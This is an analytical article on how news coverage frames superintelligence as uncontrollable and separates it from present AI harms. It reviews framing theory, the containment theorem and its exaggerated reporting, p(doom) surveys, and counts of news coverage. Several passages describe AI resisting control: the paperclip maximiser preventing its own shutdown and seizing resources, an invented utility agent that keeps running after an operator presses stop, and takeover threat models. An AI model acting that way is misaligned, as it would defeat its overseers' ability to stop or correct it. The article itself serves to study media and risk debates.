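# News coverage of superintelligence as an uncontrollable threat, and its separation from AI's present harms

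## What superintelligence, existential risk and news framing mean

Journalists who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a future machine that people will be unable to control, and often treat that danger separately from the damage AI does today. Researchers, campaigners and AI companies disagree about whether this separation makes sense and whether it does harm. Their dispute depends on how people define a few terms that are often used loosely.

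### The terms

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. No such system exists yet. The neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015) that a superintelligence might develop general relativity within an hour, while Albert Einstein needed about a decade. Writers on the subject distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match human ability.

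An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophe that left survivors with no chance of rebuilding would count. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh mentions supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear conflict as possible causes other than AI.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in 2003. Someone gives a superintelligence the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Even without malice, it would have reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips when it is off. It would also have reason to acquire metal, factories and eventually the matter in human bodies. The example depends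 on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and gathering resources.

Present harms are those that AI already causes or that people already use it to cause. One example is deepfake pornography, in which someone uses AI to put a real person's face into a sexual image and shares it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, list it with misinformation and automated decisions that reproduce social biases. Kasirzadeh prefers the term "social risks" and includes surveillance, leaks of personal data, the energy used to train AI and the displacement of workers.

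### Frames and agendas

A frame is the choice of what a news story includes and emphasises. In the standard account, *Framing* (1993) by the communication scholar Robert Entman, frames can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a particular story may do only some of these. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended US support for the other side.

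An invented case shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that an electricity company lets an AI agent, a program that can take actions by itself, run part of its network. One night the agent keeps running after an operator presses stop, and 40,000 homes lose power for three hours. The company had cut its night staff in the spring. Two reporters could take the same notes and produce these stories:

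| | "AI defies its operators" | "Homes go dark after utility cuts staff" |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People are losing the ability to stop their machines | Families sat in the cold for three hours |
| Cause | A system too complex for its makers to predict | Managers who replaced workers with software |
| Moral judgement | AI developers are gambling with everyone's future | The company put savings before customers |
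| Remedy | Halt work on more capable systems | Fine the company and restore the night shift |

Both reporters have their facts right, but the first leaves out the staff cuts and the second leaves out the stop button or puts it in the ninth paragraph. Entman thinks such omissions may matter as much as what is included, and cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened to kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when the same result was described as 400 people dying.

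Those were survey questions, though, and framing may affect newspaper readers differently. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience, because readers interpret a story through ideas they already hold. Researchers who only add up positive and negative remarks also miss differences in prominence, because they count a remark in the headline the same as one near the end. Similarly, reporters can follow the rules of objectivity and quote an opponent or two without challenging the dominant frame.

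Framing is how journalists present an issue. Agenda-setting is the power of news media to influence which issues people think important, as distinct from what they think about them, through how often and how prominently those issues are covered. If editors led with the power cut every day for a week, more people might tell pollsters that AI is a serious national problem. Some would blame the machine and others the managers. The effect on the agenda would be the same whoever they blamed, and of the two, only framing could help to explain why they disagreed.

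### How the idea reached the news

The novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machines dominating humanity as early as 1863, but the modern argument owes most to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

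People who quote the passage often leave out that condition, as the filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. They also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. By 1998, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He wrote this in a biographical note that Barrat found among papers Good's assistant had kept.

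Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) centers on what Bostrom calls the control problem, the challenge of engineering superintelligent machines so that the outcome is safe and beneficial for humanity. Writing down rules would not solve it, partly because people cannot agree on them. Koch, who reviewed the book for Scientific American, found some of Bostrom's assumptions absurd but wanted readers to take the basic theory seriously, and expected them to come away "unsettled, if not downright frightened".

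Open letters gave reporters an event to write about. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, announced the first on 11 January 2015 (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many leading AI researchers signed it. The wording of the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. The signatories recommend research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They do not mention extinction, and they come closest to loss of control when they say that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". But the standfirst of CIO's news story about the letter, *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, refers to "concerns over artificial intelligence developing beyond human control". The institute's mission gave the editor some grounds for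 that wording, but it defines the problem differently from the letter.

The Future of Life Institute's much blunter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* appeared on 22 March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter raised the two kinds of danger together. In successive questions, it asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with "propaganda and untruth", automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might replace us, and risk "loss of control of our civilization". It cited Bostrom's book in the same footnote as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues.

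Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* named extinction as the only danger from AI. It declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They gave no estimate of how likely extinction was. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, the organisation added that it was crucial to address the harm people were already feeling. But the release's headline went further than the statement by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Fortune (2023) reported the same day that experts saw threats to human survival "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics".

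Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the bleakest version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. They argue that developers cannot specify the goals a modern AI system ends up with, because they train it instead of writing it line by line. In their view, a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals at odds with human values, and it would take the resources people need to live. They say nobody can predict how it would win, just as nobody can predict which moves a chess program will use to beat a human. They want a worldwide halt to large-scale development of general AI.

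The book became a New York Times bestseller, but reviewers criticized it for different reasons. Transformer's *Book Review* describes it as a wake-up call that is unfortunately a chore to read. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". Kraus (2025) states the objection in the title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The Future of Life Institute dates its *Statement on Superintelligence* to the same month, a year before the extinction warnings of September 2026. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It has more than 134,000 signatures.

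### "Speculative" and "present"

People who contrast extinction with today's damage commonly call the first speculative and the second present. Hoes and Gilardi, for instance, describe the existential risk narrative as "largely speculative". "Speculative" describes how certain a harm is, while "present" describes when it occurs, so the two words are not opposites. People who draw this contrast often also distinguish harms caused by a person from harms caused by the system itself.

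These three things can vary separately. Mass unemployment through automation lies largely in the future and its scale is uncertain, yet lists of present harms usually include job losses. A terrorist using AI to design a deadlier pathogen is also a future and uncertain danger, but a human would be the cause, and the AI might have done exactly what its user asked. A recruitment program that marks down women does harm now, possibly without anyone having intended it. If the invented power cut had really happened, the agent that kept running after its operator pressed stop would have been an actual loss of control in the present, though on a small scale.

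The label "speculative" is disputed. Human extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to record it, so it cannot have a track record as biased software does. Those who fear it must rely on arguments, smaller incidents and estimates. Such an estimate is called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi mention an often-cited survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of such an outcome from human-level AI at 5 percent. This figure reflects researchers' beliefs rather than a measured frequency, though it may be a reasonable basis for precaution. Kasirzadeh notes that data on unprecedented risks are scarce and unreliable.

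Kasirzadeh, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, also questions the boundary between the two categories. Existential risk is usually pictured as decisive, meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the resources it needs, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The harm comes from a single source and reaches everywhere at once. Kasirzadeh also describes an accumulative existential risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. These disruptions come from many sources. Each damages a part of the economy, politics or the military, and damage to one part makes the others more fragile.

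Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals hack smart refrigerators and mirrors to steal people's identities, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of fabricated media have left too little trust for a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario does not include superintelligence, and nearly all of its elements are worse versions of what newspapers would describe as present harms.

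This is a thought experiment with no probability attached. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed by disrupting it so quickly. That explains how a collapse might reach everybody, but it is weaker evidence that the survivors could never recover, which the definition of existential risk requires. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker reading, on which harms accumulate into a catastrophe short of that. Social and existential risks overlap only on the stronger reading, and even then only partly, since Kasirzadeh does not hold that every social risk could threaten humanity's existence. Hinton separated the two much more sharply in a 2023 CNN interview that Kasirzadeh quotes, calling his own concerns "different" from Gebru's, which he said were not "existentially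 serious".

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça make a related claim about climate change, arguing that people have a "finite pool of worry" to divide among their concerns.

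## How articles present loss of control, dystopia and inevitability

*Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, examines UK newspaper stories about AI as an existential risk published in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A keyword search produced 423 articles, of which 196, in 33 newspapers, were relevant. Horváthová chose five for close reading, going through them line by line and noting the verbs, the pictures, the order of the paragraphs and the people quoted. Several of the devices described below appear in those five. A science news story from January 2021 shows more clearly how articles turn a possibility into a certainty, because its source was a mathematical proof and anyone can check what the proof establishes.

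### A theorem about containment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) concludes that no control program could guarantee in every case that a superintelligence never harms anyone.

Their proof draws on the halting problem, which is the problem of telling whether a program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can do this for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and does the opposite of the result, looping for ever if the result is "finishes" and stopping if the result is "runs for ever". The procedure would be wrong about that program, so it can't exist.

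Getting from halting to harm takes four more steps:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm checker exists. For any program and any input, it always returns the right answer, "harmful" or "harmless".
2. Take any program you like and seal it off from the outside world, so that running it can hurt nobody. Now write a second program that runs the first one and, if the first one ever finishes, opens the gates of a dam above a town.
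3. The second program does harm if the first one finishes, and otherwise it does none.
4. Run the harm checker on the second program. Its answer also reveals whether the first program finishes. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so there is no perfect harm checker.

The dam is an invented detail. Alfonseca and colleagues just call the last instruction "HarmHumans". To connect the proof with superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could run any program that any computer can run, takes the state of the world as its input, and can take at least one harmful action. A control program would then have to judge every possible program correctly, which no single algorithm can do.

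The core of the argument that superintelligence cannot be contained dates from 1953, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. That year, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about whether programs halt to other properties of programs. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), CSER researchers accepted the mathematics but objected to the conclusion people were drawing from it.

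### What does not follow

The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. CSER gave the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

Engineers can do this for much more complicated software too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only particular entry points into the code, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of the processor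 and operating system.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply. They wrote that formal verification works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", whereas a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty would have to take the whole world as input. Anthropic's results do not answer that objection, because a programmer can define "does not crash" exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of "does not harm humans". The results do refute the stronger claim, which many readers could have taken from the news, that guarantees about complex software are mathematically impossible.

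CSER also questioned the assumption that the system can run any program, because engineers could design an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary code. This has become harder now that AI agents routinely write and run their own programs, though an operator can still restrict which programs run and for how long. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious gatekeeper that blocks everything it can't prove safe. Such a gatekeeper would stop every harmful program, but it might block so much that the machine became useless. It would also fail the paper's definition of containment, which requires harmless programs to go ahead.

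"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" is fairly cautious about what its proof means in practice. It says that, in the best case, people would have to accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". It also points out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. The paper expresses doubt that people could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence, and says that computability theory cannot settle the question.

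### From "could" to "will"

The wording became stronger before any journalist saw the final paper. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, called the simulations needed for strict containment "theoretically (and practically) infeasible". The 2021 abstract ends with the word "impossible" instead. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The line below that title is more exact, since it refers to what algorithms can't do, but the opening paragraph repeats that "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". The press release omits the small error rate and the smartphones.

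Journalists mostly followed the press release. Process Online's *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* appeared in the trade press on 19 January 2021. Robitzki's *Scientists: It’d Be Impossible to Control Superintelligent AI*, on the technology site Futurism, went further. Its picture caption says that controlling a hostile AI "might be impossible", but its first sentence says humanity "will never be able to control" one. Robitzki also misunderstood the proof, writing that a containment algorithm would have to be at least as powerful as the AI and that nobody can build anything so advanced today. The limit doesn't depend on computing power, since a faster computer can't solve the halting problem either.

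Mind Matters' *Researchers: It Would Be Impossible To Control Super AI* (2021) preserves the original headline of ScienceAlert's version, "Calculations Show It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI". The ScienceAlert writer, David Nield, wrote that people could "almost definitely not" control such a machine. Several paragraphs later, he acknowledged that we can know whether some specific programs will halt, but he drew no conclusion from this crucial qualification.

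All these writers had access to a more tentative statement in the release, which quotes co-author Manuel Cebrian as asking whether machines that nobody fully understands "could at some point become uncontrollable and dangerous for humanity". Futurism and ScienceAlert both reprinted the quotation under headlines that presented the question as settled.

Other coverage was more careful. TNW's *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) referred in its headline to containment algorithms, the subject of the theorem, and its reporter wrote that the researchers had used calculations "to argue" their case. An article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted on 21 January, *Superintelligent AI May Be Impossible to Control; That's the Good News* (2021), kept "may" in its headline. The headline of Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021)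 continued "New Study Says 'No'", but its reporter emailed Manuel Alfonseca, the study's first author, who replied, "It can be controlled in some cases, but not all." Alfonseca added that the same is true of human beings, and that if nobody ever built AGI the theorem would be "just a theoretical exercise".

ScienceAlert softened its headline when it updated its story on 14 June 2023, changing "Show" to "Suggest" in *Calculations Suggest It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI* (Nield, 2023). The updated story kept the phrase "Almost definitely not".

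CSER complained in February 2021 that many popular summaries treated the paper as proof that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. If that were so, its researchers wrote, people would have to take resources away from AI safety research. The researchers called AI's unintended consequences "a great potential source of risk" and worried that readers would think safety work was pointless.

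Some later articles came close to that conclusion. The subheading of Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) calls controlling superintelligent creations "impossible". The article is uncertain about when self-improving AI will arrive, saying it "could happen in the next year or two" or might be a decade or more away. But it says that from then on people "won't be able to anticipate" the machine's plans, and that machines "will be able to harness all of the energy" on the planet and eventually in the galaxy, a claim qualified only by "in theory". Scientific American published an essay, written after the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, which states that "We now know there is no solution" to the control problem. The essay based this on a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He also co-wrote a TIME article, *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks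 More Likely Than Ever* (Barten and Yampolskiy, 2023), whose title makes a claim only about likelihood.

In these essays, unlike the 2021 news stories, the writers are arguing for a position they hold, so no one has distorted a source. The fault in the Scientific American sentence is the "we", which presents a question that specialists still dispute as settled.

### A number in place of an argument

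Surveys of machine-learning researchers have repeatedly found a median p(doom) of 5 percent. In the best-known one, the research group AI Impacts wrote in 2022 to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied, a response rate of 17 percent. In one question, the group asked respondents to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", was 5 percent, but a quarter of respondents gave it zero and 48 percent gave it 10 percent or more.

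AI Impacts ran a larger survey in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15 percent, and the median was again 5 percent. On 4 January 2024 New Scientist reported it under the headline "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". The headline presented the midpoint of a very wide spread of opinions as a collective statement, and the questions with that median were not always about extinction alone. The question about long-run outcomes gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and a more direct question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

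The answers also depend on the wording. In both years, the median estimate was 5 percent among people asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10 percent among people asked about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI. These estimates are inconsistent, because the second event is part of the first and so can't be more probable. The difference suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind, and that mentioning loss of control made the danger easier to imagine.

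The higher figure had already appeared in The New York Times in March 2023, when the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote that over 700 researchers had taken part in a survey and that half of them put the chance at 10 percent or more. This matches the median answer to the question about control, which AI Impacts had asked only a fraction of the 738 respondents.

The surveys are still worth reporting. It is news when researchers who build these systems see a real chance of catastrophe, and a 5 percent risk would be alarming in any other industry. Low response rates would bias the results if worried researchers were more or less likely to reply than others, and the totals don't show whether they were. But journalists can quote the figure without explaining it, so readers learn how worried some experts are but not what those experts think would happen. Readers can then only decide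 whether to trust the experts, because they have no argument to assess. Nautilus' comparison with Russian roulette has the same problem, though it gives no figure. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver means about a 17 percent chance of death, so "riskier" implies a p(doom) more than three times the researchers' median.

### Borrowed from the cinema

ScienceAlert illustrated its 2023 update with a still from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 kills astronauts. Robitzki's article describes an algorithm that might end humanity in a "'Terminator'-esque fashion". A Daily Mail article of 29 March 2023, one of the five in Horváthová's study, described killer robots as no longer a "sci-fi dystopia" but a "battlefield reality".

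References to films such as *The Terminator* are convenient because readers already know the plot, but they can replace an explanation. Robitzki describes an algorithm that has "somehow determined that it ought to hurt people", without saying how. The paperclip argument explains how an AI could harm people without being hostile, whereas the *Terminator* films attribute the harm to hatred of humans, which readers can dismiss more easily.

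For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and sociology in the summer of 2020 about the stories that dominate public discussion of AI. When discussing robots, the interviewees mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. They distinguished two kinds of negative story, which the paper calls "existentially spectacular", where AI surpasses people and takes over, and "individually threatening", where it endangers someone's job or safety. They thought hopeful stories were no better, because these presented AI as magic or as the solution to everything. One interviewee wondered how people would feel about AI if the first film they had seen about it were *WALL-E*, in which a small robot cleans up the rubbish humans left behind.

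Film references do not always mislead. Another interviewee pointed out that HAL had been given a mission that took priority over the crew's lives, "an error of specification from a software standpoint". This is close to what Bostrom means by the control problem. An article could make good use of the still from *2001* to explain this, but Nield's article includes the still without doing so.

### A race that nobody chose

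The Daily Mail writer also told readers that "artificial intelligence is already making a sinister impression on the world". One of Chubb and colleagues' interviewees suggested testing such sentences by replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing whether the story still makes sense. "Software is already making a sinister impression on the world" sounds odd, and most people would want to know whose software it was.

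Horváthová reads such sentences as technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. Such wording is common in articles with very different tones. Barten and Yampolskiy, writing in TIME on 27 February 2023, describe AI as "gaining capabilities" at breakneck speed, as if this happened on its own. A hopeful article in The Times, by the Oxford professors John Tasioulas and Nigel Shadbolt, describes AI as "already working with artists". These phrases all leave out the companies that train the systems and their investors.

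The metaphor of a race also leaves out the decision to pursue AI. The story has competitors, often the United States and China, but nobody who decided to hold the race, and each competitor can say that stopping would only let the other win. Years before ChatGPT, *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence* (Jones, 2015) identified competition as one of three main frames in online news about AI, along with nature and artifice. Two of Horváthová's five articles mention an "arms race".

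This criticism calls for care because competition between states is a real force, and a reporter who describes a race may be right. Good gave this competition as his reason for expecting the machines to take over. The race metaphor also does not always lead to resignation. Tasioulas and Shadbolt's headline offers "6 ways to contain AI", one of which is to halt the arms race. The Daily Mail article features sinister machines, but it also accuses Silicon Valley of cynically following money. It ends by suggesting that people abandon AI development altogether, which a writer who thought the outcome inevitable would have no reason to suggest.

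### Where the present harms go

When Nield updated the ScienceAlert story in June 2023, he added a reference to the *Pause Giant AI Experiments* letter. He quoted its sentences on "profound risks to society and humanity" and on making powerful systems only when their risks are manageable, but left out its questions about propaganda and lost jobs. Nothing in the article is false, but it told readers about only one of the two kinds of danger that the letter had raised together.

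Robitzki's article and TNW's don't mention present harms, which is perhaps fair enough in a short report on a theorem. Synced's article begins with biased AI systems and Google's dismissal of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, then introduces the containment paper as going "a step further". This presents current harms as an early stage in a progression towards superintelligence. They come up again only in a comment below the article, from a reader who thought superintelligence about as likely as time travel and wanted attention for "real issues" such as discrimination and privacy.

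That reader's complaint was the subject of a whole Guardian article on 15 May 2023, which is also among Horváthová's five. In it, the novelist Stephen Marche called discussion of extinction "silly" and "a distraction", and wanted regulation of things like social media algorithms that damage mental health. The article gives present harms the most prominence and treats extinction as the rival camp's concern, so it separates the two just as completely as alarmist coverage does. The tone is just as certain, since the headline begins "The apocalypse isn't coming", which nobody has proved either. Like the alarmists, Marche describes AI as an "alien" that its own engineers don't fully understand.

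The dissertation found that existential risk came up only in passing in most of the 196 articles, which is evidence against the idea that extinction crowds out other subjects. Even in the five, writers tended to quote somebody influential on it and then move on. The Herald's political analysis of 29 May 2023 mentions an "existential threat" because the prime minister had discussed one with AI executives, then turns to disinformation and to what AI could do for Scotland's life sciences industry. Extinction seems to have served here to introduce the nearer subjects. Such a piece would tell readers about present harms but little about how an AI catastrophe might happen.

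### Who speaks, and for how many articles

Horváthová found that the five articles relied heavily on a few men from AI companies and computer science, such as Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton. Writers presented executives and academics as one group of "experts", and only Marche questioned their motives. One of the few women in the articles appeared because someone had misused her picture. The Independent's report of 31 May 2023 on the extinction statement, headlined "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn", quotes prominent signatories without discussing what they might gain. Horváthová adds that all five articles feature people and organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, without mentioning the link. This may be right, but the affiliations need checking because the dissertation wrongly names Bostrom as the founder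 of the Future of Life Institute.

Horváthová acknowledges starting the project because the news seemed preoccupied with "distant apocalyptic futures", and opposing that preoccupation. Another reader might have coded the same texts differently. For example, Horváthová counts a quote in the Independent from someone who wants AI systems to be "loyal" as treating a machine like a person, but the speaker may only have meant that the system should do what its user wants.

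Chubb and colleagues say that theirs is "not a study of the actual narratives present in the world". They asked AI scholars which stories were dominant. Most of the scholars thought that superintelligence belonged in fiction, and they agreed that it drew attention away from what AI could already do, although they disagreed about how likely it was. The interviews are good evidence of what annoyed AI scholars in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, but they can't show that newspapers were full of stories about killer robots or that such stories distracted readers.

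The main weakness of close reading is selection. Horváthová chose the five articles to cover as many themes and attitudes as possible, which is a sensible way to find rhetorical devices but can't show how common they are. A Daily Mail article about monsters and a Herald column about Scottish industry count equally in the sample, however common each kind is among the other 191 articles. The stories about the containment theorem are even more selective, since a paper titled "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" was bound to attract alarming headlines. Finding out whether such articles are typical requires counting them across the wider coverage.

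## How much coverage goes to extinction and how much to present harms

As far as researchers have counted, most of what journalists write about AI is not about existential risk. In the largest count of AI harms described below, existential risk came up in about 7 percent of the articles that mentioned any harm from AI, while half mentioned harms like lost jobs and political deception. These figures come from content analysis, in which researchers code many texts by fixed rules to count and compare themes. The percentages depend heavily on which articles the researchers could get and what they decided to count.

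### Seven percent in 27 countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, covered English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024. They worked in five steps:

1. They searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for 41 terms such as "artificial intelligence", "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "driverless car". This gave them links to 1,218,058 articles.
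2. They kept only national news outlets, to get rid of corporate and technical blogs, and only those whose political leaning the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. That left 163,314 links.
3. They tried to download the articles. Paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links defeated them in almost three quarters of cases, and they ended up with 42,853.
4. They had GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, decide whether each article described any effect of an AI system, good or bad. It picked out 32,439. The model then listed the negative impacts in those articles, one sentence for each, and found 47,731 of them in 16,312 articles.
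5. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 1,060 impacts into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

They then compared six broad types of risk:

| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation, weaker journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, biased decisions, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
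| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Hate speech, child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, use of water and energy | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can mention several types of risk. A minority of articles mentioned existential risk, but it came up almost as often as all the content safety risks together and nearly four times as often as damage to the environment. Whether that is too much coverage depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

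Existential risk's share of the coverage depends on what it is measured against, so a campaigner can make it look larger or smaller while quoting the data accurately. It appears in 7.2 percent of the articles that mention at least one harm, or about 1,180 articles. Those are less than 3 percent of all 42,853 articles about AI. Existential risk makes up 3.5 percent of the 47,731 separate impacts, which is lower than 7.2 percent because an article that mentions extinction usually mentions other harms as well.

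Allaham and colleagues conclude that news coverage seems to focus more on "present tangible risks" than on superintelligence. Their categories don't quite support this, because they sort harms by subject, not by when they happen. A prediction that AI will replace most office workers by 2040 and a report on people who lost their jobs last week would both count as societal risks. One of the paper's own examples of a societal risk is a warning that AI might make finance so complicated that people lose control of it. So the table shows that extinction is a small part of the coverage, but not how much of the rest is about present harms.

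Outlets in Europe and the Middle East mentioned existential risk most often, in 9.0 percent of articles, compared with 6.7 percent in North America. African outlets mentioned it least often. Right-wing outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-wing outlets, in 9.1 percent of articles compared with 6.8 percent. In Oceania, the share among right-wing outlets was 23.1 percent, but these outlets supplied very few articles, and three out of 13 would produce that figure.

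### How well the language model sorted

A language model classified most of the articles, so its errors affect the results. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's selections that were correct with the share of relevant items it selected. A perfect score is 1. In the first filter, which identified articles that described any impact, GPT-4o scored 0.82 on 300 articles labelled by one of the researchers. Its average score for sorting impacts into categories was lower, at 0.60. Allaham and colleagues therefore limited their comparison to the six types of risk for which the model found at least 70 percent of the cases that human coders identified.

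Existential risk was one of the easier types for GPT-4o to identify. It found 95 percent of the 38 cases that human coders had found in their sample, but a quarter of the impacts it labelled existential belonged in other categories. If it made the same errors in the whole collection, it overcounted, and the true share of articles is nearer 6 percent than 7.

The model's instructions, printed in an appendix, also contain what looks like a copying mistake. They define "existential_threats" as risks involving unequal access to AI, fairness, accountability and transparency, which is almost word for word the paper's definition of ethical risks. The model seems to have relied on the label rather than the definition, since it could hardly have found 36 of the 38 cases otherwise. The mistake may explain some of the false alarms.

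### A taxonomy without extinction

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, looks at six countries in more detail: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used the same period and much the same procedure, and found 12,385 articles that mentioned harms. This time they sorted the harms with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks into seven domains.

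None of the seven domains is called existential risk. Stories about superintelligence mostly belong under "AI system safety, failures & limitations", which includes AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. That domain also includes unreliable AI, so it would cover a driverless car that stops in heavy rain as well as a machine that wipes out humanity.

In the United States, 20.1 percent of the articles mentioned something in this domain, and the other countries ranged from 14.4 percent in Australia to 21.4 percent in Israel. The classification puts two subjects together in this domain, so the American figure doesn't mean that a fifth of the country's coverage is about AI takeover. This limitation remains even though GPT-4o sorted the impacts accurately this time, with an average F1 score of 0.90 on a test sample of 300.

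Nearer harms again got the most coverage. In the United States and South Africa, journalists wrote most often about socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as inequality and worse jobs. In the other four countries, the most common domain was misuse by malicious people, including disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. That domain also includes weapons capable of mass harm, so a story about terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon would count as misuse even if it mentioned the end of the world.

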